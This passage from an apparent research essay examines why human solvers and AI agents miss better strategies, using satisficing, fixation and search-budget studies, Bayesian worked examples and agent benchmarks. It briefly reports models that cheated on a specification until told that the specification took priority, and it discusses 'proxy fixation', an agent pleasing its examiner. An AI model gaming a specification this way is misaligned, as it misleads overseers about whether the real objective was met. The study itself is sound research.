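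Under satisficing, limited search and method fixation, a solver who is shown the better strategy should adopt it because she wants what the experimenter asked for, though a satisficer may not bother to switch. Showing the solver the better strategy is therefore most useful for identifying proxy fixation. It is less useful for identifying inability, because a solver who can carry out a strategy after seeing it might never have found it herself.

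Removing the first solution often can't distinguish a satisficer from a solver with a fixed method. All the students in Crooks and McNeil's ten-problem group found the short method once the recipe stopped working. We would expect this if the recipe had been holding their attention, but also if they had been content with any correct answer, since the recipe no longer gave one. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the students had been looking for an alternative before the recipe failed, or whether they would have found the short method if simply asked for the best solution.

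An instruction to find the best solution should help a satisficer most, but it could also help someone who had misunderstood the task. Ozer and Nti's models stopped cheating once the researchers told them that the specification took priority. If an instruction similarly corrected a jar solver's understanding of the task, the solver might appear to have adopted a higher standard. Asking solvers to restate the task before they start would reveal some of these misunderstandings.

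Only satisficing and limited search make a firm prediction about when the solver stops. *Reveree* (2026) uses evidence about stopping to study AI agents that try to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Of 852 failed runs, half ended because the agent used up its budget and a quarter because it gave up. Most of the others reached a limit on planning rounds.

OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly ran out of budget. Telling Codex not to give up made 10% to 15% of its abandoned runs succeed, and raising the budget from $3 to $5 did the same for 14% of Claude Opus's failures. Each change addressed the limit that had stopped the agent, but most runs still failed, often because the agent used up the larger budget too or reached another limit.

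An agent that gives up with no answer isn't quite a satisficer, since it hasn't found an option it considers good enough. It may have stopped because it expected further search to find nothing. Stopping early is therefore strong evidence that the budget didn't limit the search, but weaker evidence that the agent had a low standard.

### A worked example

The table shows only which way each result should move. To combine several results, we need the success rate each explanation predicts. The figures in this example are invented.

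Suppose a language model has missed the short method, and we give limited search, satisficing and proxy fixation a prior probability of one third each. We run the model ten times with a larger budget, then ten times with the original budget and an instruction to find the best solution. Limited search predicts a success rate of 0.5 in the first test and 0.2 in the second, satisficing predicts 0.1 and 0.6, and proxy fixation predicts 0.1 in both.

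The model uses the short method in 2 of the 10 runs with a larger budget and 5 of the 10 with the new instruction. If runs are independent and an explanation predicts a success rate of s, the probability of exactly k successes in ten runs is

C(10, k) · s^k · (1 - s)^(10 - k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. Multiplying the probabilities for the two tests shows how well each explanation predicted the results. Because the starting probabilities are equal, we can divide each product by the sum of the three to get the updated probability.

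| Explanation | Probability of 2 in 10 with a larger budget | Probability of 5 in 10 with "find the best" | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited search | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.0012 | 3% |
| Satisficing | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.0389 | 96% |
| Proxy fixation | 0.194 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 | 1% |

Satisficing fits the results best. It predicted about one success in the first test and six in the second, which is close to what happened. Limited search predicted five and then two. Proxy fixation fit the first test as well as satisficing did, but it predicted a success rate of 0.1 in the second, which would make the five observed successes very unlikely.

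Twenty runs are too few to justify 96% confidence, because the calculation assumes that one explanation accounts for every run. Suppose the model satisfices in half of its runs and exhausts its budget in the other half. The predicted success rates are then the averages of the two explanations' rates, 0.3 and 0.4, and the product is 0.047. This mixture fits the results slightly better than satisficing alone. If we had included it as a fourth possibility with an equal starting probability, it would have ended at 54% and satisficing at 45%.

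The calculation also treats the runs as independent, but runs of one model often begin with the same bad idea, and students from one class may have learned the same habits. If the average correlation between runs is ρ, then n runs carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.11, ten runs count as about five, and the probability of satisficing falls to 79%. With a correlation of 0.44, they count as about two, and the probability falls to 53%.

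We also left out method fixation. Suppose it predicts success rates of 0.2 and 0.3, since extra time and a request for the best solution might each help a fixated solver a little. If all four explanations start out equally likely, the same results put satisficing at 54% and method fixation at 44%. Nearly half of the earlier confidence in satisficing came from leaving out its closest competitor.

More runs may not solve this problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example that amounts to tossing a coin to compare two theories, that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both theories are equally wrong. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more over a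 third of the time, and one theory then looks at least a million times more probable than the other.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents real cases of this from macroeconomics and neuroscience, in which nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures showed little difference in fit. More data gradually reduces the influence of the starting probabilities, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes errors in the model itself as more troublesome. In the example, the starting probabilities of one third each would soon stop mattering, but the missing explanation would remain a problem.

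Adding "something else" as a fourth explanation partly solves this problem. Suppose that, under this explanation, every number of successes from 0 to 10 is equally likely in each test. The probability of the results is then 1/121, or about 0.008. If all four explanations start out equally likely, "something else" ends at 17% and satisficing at 80%. We could also replace the invented success rates with measured ones by testing solvers when we already know why they missed the strategy. For example, we could tell one group to stop at the first correct answer and give another group less time, then measure how much each improves when we lift the restriction.

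## How often people miss the better strategy

The success rates in the last example were invented, but researchers have measured some real ones for people. The base rate of a strategy is the share of comparable solvers who find it under the same conditions. If most people miss a strategy, we have little reason to suspect anything unusual about an agent that also misses it.

How often people miss the better strategy depends heavily on the conditions. In water-jar problems, the share of students who use the short method can fall from about three quarters to none after a few minutes of practice.

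### Luchins's experiments

Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling. In the basic experiment, as Shulman describes it, people began with six problems that only the recipe B - A - 2C could solve. Problems 7 and 8 allowed both the recipe and a short method. Problem 9 allowed only the short method, to break the habit, and problems 10 and 11 allowed both again. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the answers to problems 7 and 8 used the recipe. Even after problem 9, more than 60% of the answers to problems 10 and 11 still used it.

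*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that some of Luchins's volunteers gave up on the problem on which the recipe failed and called it impossible. People who hadn't practised the recipe generally used the short method, so Luchins blamed the situation he had put people in rather than a basic human tendency. The same article reports that most expert chess players missed a quick checkmate when a familiar, slower one was available.

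He also tried to prevent the effect. In the best-known attempt, he had some volunteers write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the first problem that allowed both methods. He and Edith Luchins reviewed such attempts in a 1950 paper and judged that their efforts to prevent or weaken the habit had mostly failed. (Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments, reprints the paper's opening.) This judgment covers all their measures together, so the warning may have worked better or worse than the rest.

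The experimenters gave people real jars and water in 1950, but that didn't help much either. They suspected that people had brought their usual attitudes to arithmetic into the experiment. A later paper, *Einstellung defused*, reports two experiments that also compared real jars, used at a sink, with a version in which people couldn't handle the jars. Its title suggests that the real jars helped more this time.

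Time pressure made people stick to the recipe more, and so did instructions that stressed speed. Shulman cites a 1950 experiment by Milton Rokeach that varied how long people had to think between seeing a problem and writing their answer. The groups with the least time gave the most rigid answers. This fits limited search, but it may also reflect satisficing, since people in a hurry may settle for less.

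Stress had a less consistent effect. In another 1950 study, Robert Harris put people under stress by being abusive, giving them an unsolvable problem, or telling them they had strong neurotic tendencies. Under stress, people took longer to find the short method when the recipe failed, but were no more likely to use the recipe when both methods worked. So even for one task and one kind of person, the effect of a condition can depend on which problem the researcher counts.

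### How much practice matters

Luchins believed that practice problems beyond the first made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil tested this belief by giving six groups of students different amounts of practice. The table shows how many students used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed either method, how many solved the problem that required the short method, and how many used it on both of the next two problems.

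| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both later problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

About a quarter of the students who had no practice didn't use the short method on both early problems, so a solver can miss it without having practised another method.

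Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong. The middle row supports them, since success fell sharply after twenty and forty problems, but in the top row most of the drop comes with the first practice problem, as Luchins would have expected. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only 9 to 21 students each, so the differences between the five practised groups in the top row could easily be due to chance. For example, the ten-problem group's 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

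The figures in the bottom row also fall steadily, but they are inconsistent with the paper's text. They imply that 52 of the 81 students used the short method on both later problems, whereas the text gives the number as 44.

### Classic insight problems

Insight problems are puzzles that people tend to solve suddenly, once they see the situation differently. Maier (1931), in *Reasoning in Humans*, asked 61 students at the University of Chicago to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room contained poles, pliers, chairs and extension cords. Most of the solutions were easy, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. Each time a student found one of these, Maier asked for another, until the student thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum.

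Without help, 24 students (39%) found the pendulum solution. When the other 37 were ready to give up, normally after at least ten minutes, Maier walked past the cord and set it swaying slightly, as if by accident. If that failed, he handed them a pair of pliers and said that they needed no other object. Another 23 then found the solution, 19 of them after only the first hint, while the remaining 14 never did.

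Extra time probably doesn't explain the late successes. Maier gave 55 other people as long as they liked and asked them to try for at least half an hour. Of those who found the pendulum, 80% did so in the first ten minutes. In the main group, about half of those who found it did so only after a hint, on average 42 seconds after the hint that worked. They could clearly carry out the strategy once they had thought of it. Many had been repeating variations on their earlier solutions, which looks like method fixation.

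Maier measured how often people find one particular further solution when asked for another, not how often they overlook a better one. He had asked them to tie the cords together, and an extension cord does that perfectly well, so the 61% who didn't find the pendulum unaided hadn't all missed a better strategy.

People solve insight problems at widely different rates. In the nine-dot problem, they must draw four straight lines, without lifting the pen, that pass through every dot in a three-by-three square. The lines have to extend beyond the square. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, only 6% of participants solved it at the first attempt. On a later retest, between 20% and 37% of each of the study's four groups solved it. A puzzle with eight coins was about as hard at first (8%), while 46% solved problems in which they had to move matchsticks.

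In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. According to *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*, the solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Duncker thought people missed this because they saw the box only as a container, a difficulty psychologists call functional fixedness.

If people miss the solution because of habit, those most prone to habits might do worst. *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?* tested this with a separate task that measures how often people give a learned response when they should withhold it. People who solved the candle problem made slightly fewer of these errors, but the difference was well within chance. The same measure predicted success on a pyramid puzzle. These results don't rule out Duncker's explanation, because someone with few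 strong habits can still see a box as a container.

### People on tests of unusual tool use

Researchers have built several tests of whether AI systems can find unusual uses for ordinary objects, and some have tested people too. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 written problems, such as heating leftover pizza in a hotel room with an iron, a kettle, some foil and a few other things. About a fifth of the problems had no solution, and a good answer to those had to point that out.

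Answers to 323 of the problems came from 252 people in the UK, recruited online. Each person answered up to five problems, and each problem got about six answers. A separate group of people in the US judged whether the answers were right. The main text gives no time limit.

A randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time. Most of the language models, all from 2023 or earlier, scored 35% to 42%, and the two best, GPT-4 and Claude 2, also scored lower than people. When Tian and colleagues counted a problem as solved if most of the answers to it were correct, people scored 79.3% and GPT-4 73.3%. When they took the best human answer to each problem, people scored nearly 100%. The human success rate on this test therefore ranges from 65% to almost 100%, depending on whether an agent is compared with one person or with the best of several.

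A "correct" answer could also include unnecessary steps. If someone heats the pizza with steam from the kettle when it would be easier to wrap it in foil and iron it, they may have missed a better strategy, but their answer still counts as correct. The 65.1% therefore overstates how often people found the best method on the problems that had one. Tian and colleagues judged efficiency separately. When they tested GPT-4 on all the solvable problems, it gave an efficient solution only 18.9% of the time.

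In *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024), the problems are parts of a longer task. An agent has to escape from a series of rooms by, for example, using soap to loosen a rusty zip. Even a player who knew every answer would need more than 100 steps, and according to the paper, a person may take up to an hour. Without hints, the models of the time made only 15% progress on average, far behind people.

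The agents' set-up probably made them look worse. The basic agent kept only its last ten steps in memory, whereas a person can remember an object they saw twenty minutes ago. When Qian and colleagues added a list of unsolved tasks and a step for considering possible uses of each tool, the agents needed nearly 50% fewer hints. Some of the original gap therefore came from how the agent was organised, not from the ideas the underlying model could generate.

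Human results are much weaker on a newer test. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a household task and the parts of several objects, then asks the solver to choose the best object and the best part of it to use. Ten people with backgrounds in science or engineering worked on 100 of the tasks. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, worked on about 14,000.

| Solver | Right object and part | Right object |
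|---|---|---|
| People | 14.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.9% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| Average of ten models | 19.1% | 51.5% |

Only one answer to each task counted as right. A language model had compared it with the alternatives and removed objects that seemed better. After answering, the ten people saw the official answer and the argument for it, and rated how persuasive it was, giving an average of 3.58 out of 5. They evidently doubted some of the official answers, so some of their "wrong" answers may have been good ones rather than failures to find a better strategy.

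### What a base rate can tell us

Suppose 20% of people find a strategy within five minutes, and an agent finds it in 3 of 20 runs, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate runs from about 3% to 38%, which includes 20%. An agent with a true rate of 20% would succeed three times or fewer in 41% of 20-run tests. The misses are therefore not evidence of a fault specific to the agent.

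The twenty runs also don't show that the agent is as good as people, because they can't rule out a true rate of 10%, half the human one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, we would need about 110 runs, even if we knew the human rate exactly. If the 20% came from ten successes among 50 people, the true human rate could be from about 10% to 34%.

The base rate also affects how strongly a single miss suggests a fault. Suppose an agent with a fault such as proxy fixation would never use the strategy, and an agent without the fault would use it as often as people do, with probability b. One miss then multiplies the odds that the agent has the fault by 1/(1 - b).

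| Task | People who succeed | One miss multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Nine dots, first attempt | 6% | 1.06 |
| Both early jar problems, after 40 practice problems | 7% | 1.08 |
| Maier's pendulum, no hints | 39% | 1.6 |
| Both early jar problems, no practice | 76% | 4.2 |
| Jar problem that required the short method, no practice | 95% | 21 |

Nearly everyone misses the solution to the nine-dot problem at first, so missing it is almost no evidence of a fault. Failing the last problem in the table is strong evidence of one, though the fault could equally be inability. A researcher who wants to find out whether an agent has an unusual defect should therefore use tasks that most comparable people get right.

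### Equal rates, different causes

A base rate can't show why the agent missed the strategy. Even if an agent and a group of students use the recipe equally often, the agent may be trying to please its examiner while the students have got stuck on the big jar. A high human rate also wouldn't rule out a fault in the agent. If most of the students were trying to please the examiner too, the rate would show only that proxy fixation was common among people.

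CreativityBench gives some evidence that similar rates can have different causes. The models did noticeably worse when the right answer was a rare use for an object, while people's success depended much less on this. Qian and colleagues conclude that people struggled mainly with the amount of text, which described every part of every object, and that the models struggled with how objects physically work. This is plausible, but the human results cover only 100 tasks, and dividing them into three or four groups leaves too few in each to rule out a sizeable effect of rarity on people.

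The models also failed differently when they had to ask for each object's description instead of getting all the descriptions at once. GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.6 turns per task, and its success rate fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. When it chose both the wrong object and the wrong part, it had looked at the right object in only 8.3% of cases. This looks more like stopping its search too early than misunderstanding physics, so one model can fail at similar rates for different reasons in two versions of a test.

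The human rate is also ambiguous. If 20% of people find a strategy, one person in five might always find it and the others never, or everyone might find it on one attempt in five. An agent's 3 successes in 20 runs resemble the second case because they come from repeated attempts by a single solver. Tian and colleagues found that people tended to answer a problem either perfectly or not at all, whereas GPT-4's answers were more often partly right or inefficient, a difference that an average does not show.

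We can learn more about causes by comparing two base rates than from either rate alone. Crooks and McNeil's randomly assigned groups differed in little but the practice, so the practice very probably caused most of the extra misses. To find out whether practice has the same effect on an agent, we would have to run it both with and without the practice problems.

### What makes a comparison fair

People and agents should be equally new to the problem. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 students who had already heard of the water jar problem, and the sleep study counted only problems the participant didn't know. A language model has probably read the solution to the nine-dot problem many times. If it solves the problem, the human rate of 6% is the wrong comparison, and researchers would do better to write a new problem that needs the same kind of idea.

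The people an agent is compared with should also have had the same recent experience. An agent whose instructions include three worked examples of one method is in much the same position as a student who has just practised it, so its misses should be compared with those of practised students. Compared with unpractised students, it might look defective even though people do the same thing after a few examples.

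People and the agent need the same objective, and it should be clear that both have understood it. If people think any working answer will do while the agent is told to use the fewest steps, their rates of missing the better strategy measure different things. Asking both to restate the task beforehand would help here too.

The search budget is harder to match, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a minute of human thought. Researchers can instead record how the success rate rises with time for people and with tokens for the agent. Results from Maier's comparison group suggest that the human rate for the pendulum rises little after ten minutes. If the agent's rate has also levelled off, a difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to the budget. If either rate is still rising, the choice of time and token limits could determine which solver looks better.

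Finally, the same judges should mark both sets of answers by the same standard, preferably without knowing who wrote them. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds pictures to 100 MacGyver problems and has GPT-5.2 score the answers on six qualities. Those scores can't be compared with the 65.1% for people, because that figure came from human judges using different categories, and the people solving the problems saw no pictures. The number of attempts must also match, so an agent that submits one answer should be compared with one person, not with the best of six.

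## What happens when the search budget changes

The most direct way to test whether a solver's search was too short is to give it a larger budget. But it makes sense to check first whether the solver used its original budget, because if it stopped with forty seconds left, the time limit didn't end its search.

### Giving up and running out

*Reveree* makes this check for nine models, all now behind the frontier. Each model could spend up to $3 on each of 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, in which it had to find a piece of text hidden in a program. The models failed in very different ways.

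Codex nearly always gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95% of its failures and Claude Opus 4.7 in 85%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a limit on planning rounds in 45%. GPT-5 ran out of budget in 69% of its failures and gave up in only 2%, while its successor GPT-5.4 ran out in 73% and gave up in 24%, so two versions of one model can stop for different reasons.

Removing the limit that had stopped an agent seldom turned a failure into a success, as the full results show.

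| Model and change | Failures of that kind | Solved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, persistence setting | 47 | 15% |
| Codex, persistence and no-give-up settings | 41 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5, $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5, 50 planning rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 11% |

These percentages represent very few runs. The larger budget turned about four of Opus's failures and three of GPT-5's into successes, and the extra planning rounds did so for one.

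The paper concludes that the agents were mostly limited by competence rather than resources. On the harder of its two puzzle collections, successful and failed runs differed little until the agent had to understand what the program was doing. Agents recognised the program's central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, and worked out what a correct input must look like in 49% and 19%, respectively. Since 85% of successes came in the first five minutes, spending a little more money at the end of a long run was unlikely to add many.

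This is good evidence that most of the failures were not near misses. It is weaker evidence of inability, because $5 isn't much more than $3. One of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Erdős conjectures succeeded only after spending $405. Method fixation also predicts that a larger budget will help little, and the failed runs contained more repeated commands and repeated analysis of the whole program.

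More thinking before each step didn't reliably help either. When the researchers raised Opus 4.7's reasoning effort from low to extra-high, its success rate on a subset of the harder puzzles fell from 52% to 45%. Codex and GPT-5 improved at their highest setting but did worse at medium effort than at their usual setting.

### Searching a source that has failed

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent may run out of budget because it kept searching where it had no reason to expect an answer, rather than because the budget was too small.

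Researchers gave seven AI agents questions that require two facts from different articles. Each question came with a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agents had eight actions, including the final answer. In some runs the researchers broke the search tool so that it returned paragraphs from another question's collection. The tool could fail throughout, fail from the third result on, or recover after one, two or three failures. An agent would therefore do badly on some questions if it always left at the first bad result, and on others if it never left.

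To find out how an agent judged a result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result had been useful. The original agent never saw the question or the reply, so neither could affect what it did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. All but one of the models also recognised at least 77% of the helpful paragraphs when they first found them, so they weren't just calling everything useless.

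Most of the agents kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer at that point. For the three smallest models, answering after five useless results succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for continuing to search.

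One might try to measure whether agents respond to bad results by checking whether they stop more often after four or five failures than after one or two. But if the tool fails from the start, more failures also mean that more time has passed. A simulated agent that always stopped at the sixth action, whatever it had found, did very well on this measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of the same length:

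Δ = P(answers, if every result so far seemed useless) - P(answers, if the latest seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful)

Suppose two agents have each seen five results. The first agent judged all five useless, while the other judged the second result useful and the next three useless. If a run of useless results makes an agent stop, the first agent should be more likely to answer, and Δ should be positive. If an agent stops because of elapsed time or a deadline, Δ should be zero.

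A negative Δ is harder to interpret, because an agent that has already found something useful may have good reason to answer. The researchers used a statistical model to separate this influence from the effect of useless results. In the three smallest models, each further useless result changed the chance of answering by -0.02 to -0.01, so useless results hardly affected whether they stopped.

### Telling the agents when to stop

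Perhaps the agents lacked information that would have made them stop. Zhang and colleagues tested several possibilities on four open models, the largest being Qwen3-32B.

| Condition | What changed | Δ across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | -0.11 to -0.02 |
| Permission | The agent may answer from memory | -0.32 to +0.01 |
| Budget | Permission, the number of actions left, and a warning that no answer counts as wrong | -0.20 to 0.00 |
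| Stated rule | Permission, and an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row | -0.31 to +0.09 |
| Call cost | Budget, and a charge for each search | -0.19 to +0.09 |
| Running count | The agent sees how many useless results it has had in a row and must weigh its options | -0.24 to -0.14 |
| Enforced rule | After five useless results in a row, answering is the only action left | +0.33 to +0.37 |
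| Budget and enforced rule | Both | +0.19 to +0.27 |

The unaided prompt told agents that they answer questions "by interacting with" a knowledge base. An agent might reasonably have read this as a requirement to find the answer there, which would make consulting the source a kind of proxy objective. But two of the small models behaved almost the same when they were allowed to answer from memory, so this reading can't be the main explanation for them. Qwen3-8B did stop sooner when given that permission, but it did so indiscriminately. Even when the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

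The stated budget had a clearer effect. The three smallest models now usually answered a question with a broken tool, but they typically waited until the last action to do so. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models waited correspondingly longer.

| Model, told its budget | Typical action at which it answered | Searches per question with a broken tool | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
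| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 30.0% → 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 28.3% → 29.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 42.6% → 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 55.1% → 55.1% |

Under the enforced rule, all four models answered at the same action with either budget. For the five models with clear results, the rule also raised success by 3 to 10 percentage points over the unaided agents, because it made the models act on judgments that were already accurate.

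Success rates would not have shown this difference. With eight actions, Qwen3-8B answered 46% of questions correctly when told its budget and 47% under the enforced rule. Qwen2.5-7B did considerably better with the stated budget than with the rule. An agent that waits for the deadline and one that responds to evidence can have the same success rate, so telling them apart requires changing the deadline.

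The rule isn't a general remedy. Its limit of five worked well because the tool always recovered within three failures or not at all. When the researchers made the tool recover after five failures instead, the rule forced an answer just before the recovery and lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points. Real search tools also tend to fail less obviously than one that returns paragraphs about something else. When the paragraphs were on the right topic but still off target, the open models judged the results less accurately, but they still mostly kept searching after calling five results useless.

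Stronger models may be better at using the evidence to decide when to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. Someone who saw only how these runs ended would think they showed limited search. The same may be true of some Claude runs in *Reveree* that used up their $3 budget.

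### Estimating what a task will take

To use a budget well, an agent needs some idea of how much more of it the task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could estimate this. They recorded each model working on a task, then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to either give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

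The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required searching, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. The budget was money, time and storage space in the warehouse task and mostly tokens in the others.

The models' estimates were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Their ranges rarely contained the true figure more than half the time, even on successful runs. On runs that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly switched to calling it infeasible in the last fifth. Task performance was only weakly related to estimation accuracy.

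This kind of optimism should make an agent search for too long. In the earlier example with values between 0 and 1, suppose each look costs 0.02 but the agent believes it costs 0.01. It will hold out for at least 0.86 instead of 0.8 and take about seven looks on average instead of five. Its average payoff falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, but an agent that can't tell a hopeless task from a promising one may lose much more.

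The estimates were still useful. If an agent had stopped the first time it called a task impossible, it would have used 28% to 64% fewer tokens on failed runs, depending on the model, and its success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues calculated these figures from the recordings, so they don't show that agents would stop at the right time on their own. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to estimate its chances with a broken tool, its own estimates favoured answering immediately on 595 occasions, but it did so on only 32 of them.

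### People with three seconds to choose

People also adjust their search to the time available, though not quite as a simple satisficer would. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) showed 41 hungry students sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks and gave them three seconds to choose one. The students had already rated every snack, so the researchers knew which one in each set each student liked best. Students received the snack they had chosen in one of the rounds, and had to stay for half an hour afterwards with nothing else to eat. If they had failed to choose in time on that round, they lost $3.

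An eye tracker recorded which snacks the students looked at, which made it possible to compare three models of when they stopped looking. In the first, a student loses nothing by looking, so she should look at as many snacks as time allows and then take the best. In the second, she is a satisficer, who should take the first snack that meets her standard, without looking back at earlier ones, and settle for something worse only if time runs out. In the third, the chance of stopping rises with both the time passed and the value of the best snack seen so far.

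The third model fitted best. The students were good at choosing the best of the snacks they had seen, but they were no more likely to look at a good snack than a bad one. So a student who has time to look at six snacks will not see the best one in about a third of the sets of nine, and in more than 60% of the sets of sixteen. More time should reduce these misses. But students were also more likely to stop once they had seen something they liked, as satisficing predicts, so both explanations apply here.

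Every round had a three-second limit, so the experiment can't show whether students became more willing to stop because of the time they had already spent or because the deadline was near. Doubling the limit, as Zhang and colleagues did with their agents, would help separate the two explanations.

Other research on shoppers also counts against a fixed level. Lu and Hutchinson (2017) fitted several models of search to eye-tracking data and found that a model with a constant threshold did worse than one in which the value of further search changes as the search goes on. Caplin and colleagues found little sign that their students lowered their level over a two-minute round, so people may lower it in some settings and not in others.

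A shorter deadline can also change how people search. *Preference in the harried eye of the beholder* describes an eye-tracking study in which people under time pressure looked at things faster, filtered out some of the information and changed their strategy. So if someone misses a strategy in one minute but finds it in five, she may have searched better with the extra time, rather than just for longer.

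### A larger allowance and a lower price

An experimenter can make a search budget more generous by raising the allowance, which is the most a solver may spend, or by lowering the price, which is what each look takes away from her payoff. Giving a jar solver five minutes instead of one raises the allowance. Deducting one cent instead of ten for every second she takes lowers the price.

Suppose solvers have one minute to search. A satisficer who stops with forty seconds left wouldn't use four more minutes, though she may raise her standard if the price of searching falls. A solver who is still searching when the minute ends needs the extra time rather than a lower price.

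Suppose again that each look reveals a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and count any value above 0.9 as excellent. The satisficer in this table stops when she finds a value that meets her reservation value, which is 0.8 when each look deducts 0.02 from her payoff and 0.9 when it deducts 0.005. The other solver ignores the deduction and uses every look she has.

| Solver | Finds an excellent option in 5 looks | In 20 looks |
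|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, each look costs 0.02 | 34% | 49% |
| Satisficer, each look costs 0.005 | 41% | 88% |
| Solver who uses every look, at either price | 41% | 88% |

The larger allowance helps even the satisficer a little, because five looks are sometimes too few to reach her standard. Lowering the price raises her success by 7 percentage points when she has five looks and by 39 points when she has twenty. Changing the price is therefore a better test for satisficing when the allowance is already generous.

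People seem to respond to how much effort searching takes. Caplin and colleagues' students accepted less when harder sums made each option more work to check. The evidence for language models is much less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' call-cost condition, a correct answer earned 1 point and each search deducted 0.05, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. After five useless results, the small models would have done better to answer even if searches had carried no deduction. With the deduction, they still waited for the deadline, and their average score after deductions was almost the same as with the stated budget alone.

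Claude Haiku 4.5 changed far more. With the price in its prompt, it answered 98.5% of the questions on which the tool never worked, and its overall success was 66%, compared with 52% for the unaided model on the same questions. But the researchers also used the prompt to tell Haiku that it could answer from memory, how many actions it had left, and that an unanswered question would earn nothing. They didn't give it those instructions without the price, so the price may have had little to do with the improvement. Haiku also still didn't base its decisions to stop searching on the evidence.

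This experiment was not designed to detect satisficing either. It introduced a penalty for searching to agents that were already searching too long, whereas the test for satisficing is to lower the penalty for an agent that stops too soon. It is also unclear whether a language model treats such a penalty as a reason to stop searching. A student feels the effort of doing another sum whatever the instructions say, but a model may be able to ignore a 0.05-point penalty because it is only stated in the prompt.

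### One long run or several short ones

Even when an agent does better with a larger budget, it may not have searched more deeply. Agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent that fails with $3 and succeeds with $5 may have been luckier the second time. It may also have spent the extra money starting again from scratch, which gives it another chance to begin with a good idea.

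Luck could account for much of the improvement in *Reveree*, which reports no repeated runs under the same conditions. The researchers did take puzzles that a model had solved, change only their names, and run them again. On the harder collection, GPT-5 then failed 30% of these puzzles and Opus 4.7 failed 8%. The paper attributes these failures to reliance on surface cues, but some may have been due to chance.

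Suppose the changes in outcome were all due to chance, and each model's overall success rate stays the same from one run to the next. Then as many failures must turn into successes as successes into failures. On a second try with the same $3, GPT-5, which had solved 39% of these puzzles, would have solved roughly 19% of its earlier failures. Opus, which had solved 48%, would have solved about 7% of its own. With the larger budget, GPT-5 solved 10% of its earlier failures and Opus solved 14%. The extra $2 may therefore have done nothing for GPT-5, and perhaps half of Opus's few new successes would have happened without it.

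Chance is less likely to explain Zhang and colleagues' results. When they reran two of their unaided agents with identical settings, average success changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

Researchers should first rerun the failures with the original budget to control for luck. To find out whether depth matters, they can then compare one long run with several short ones of the same total cost. Suppose a $3 run succeeds 20% of the time. If three such runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

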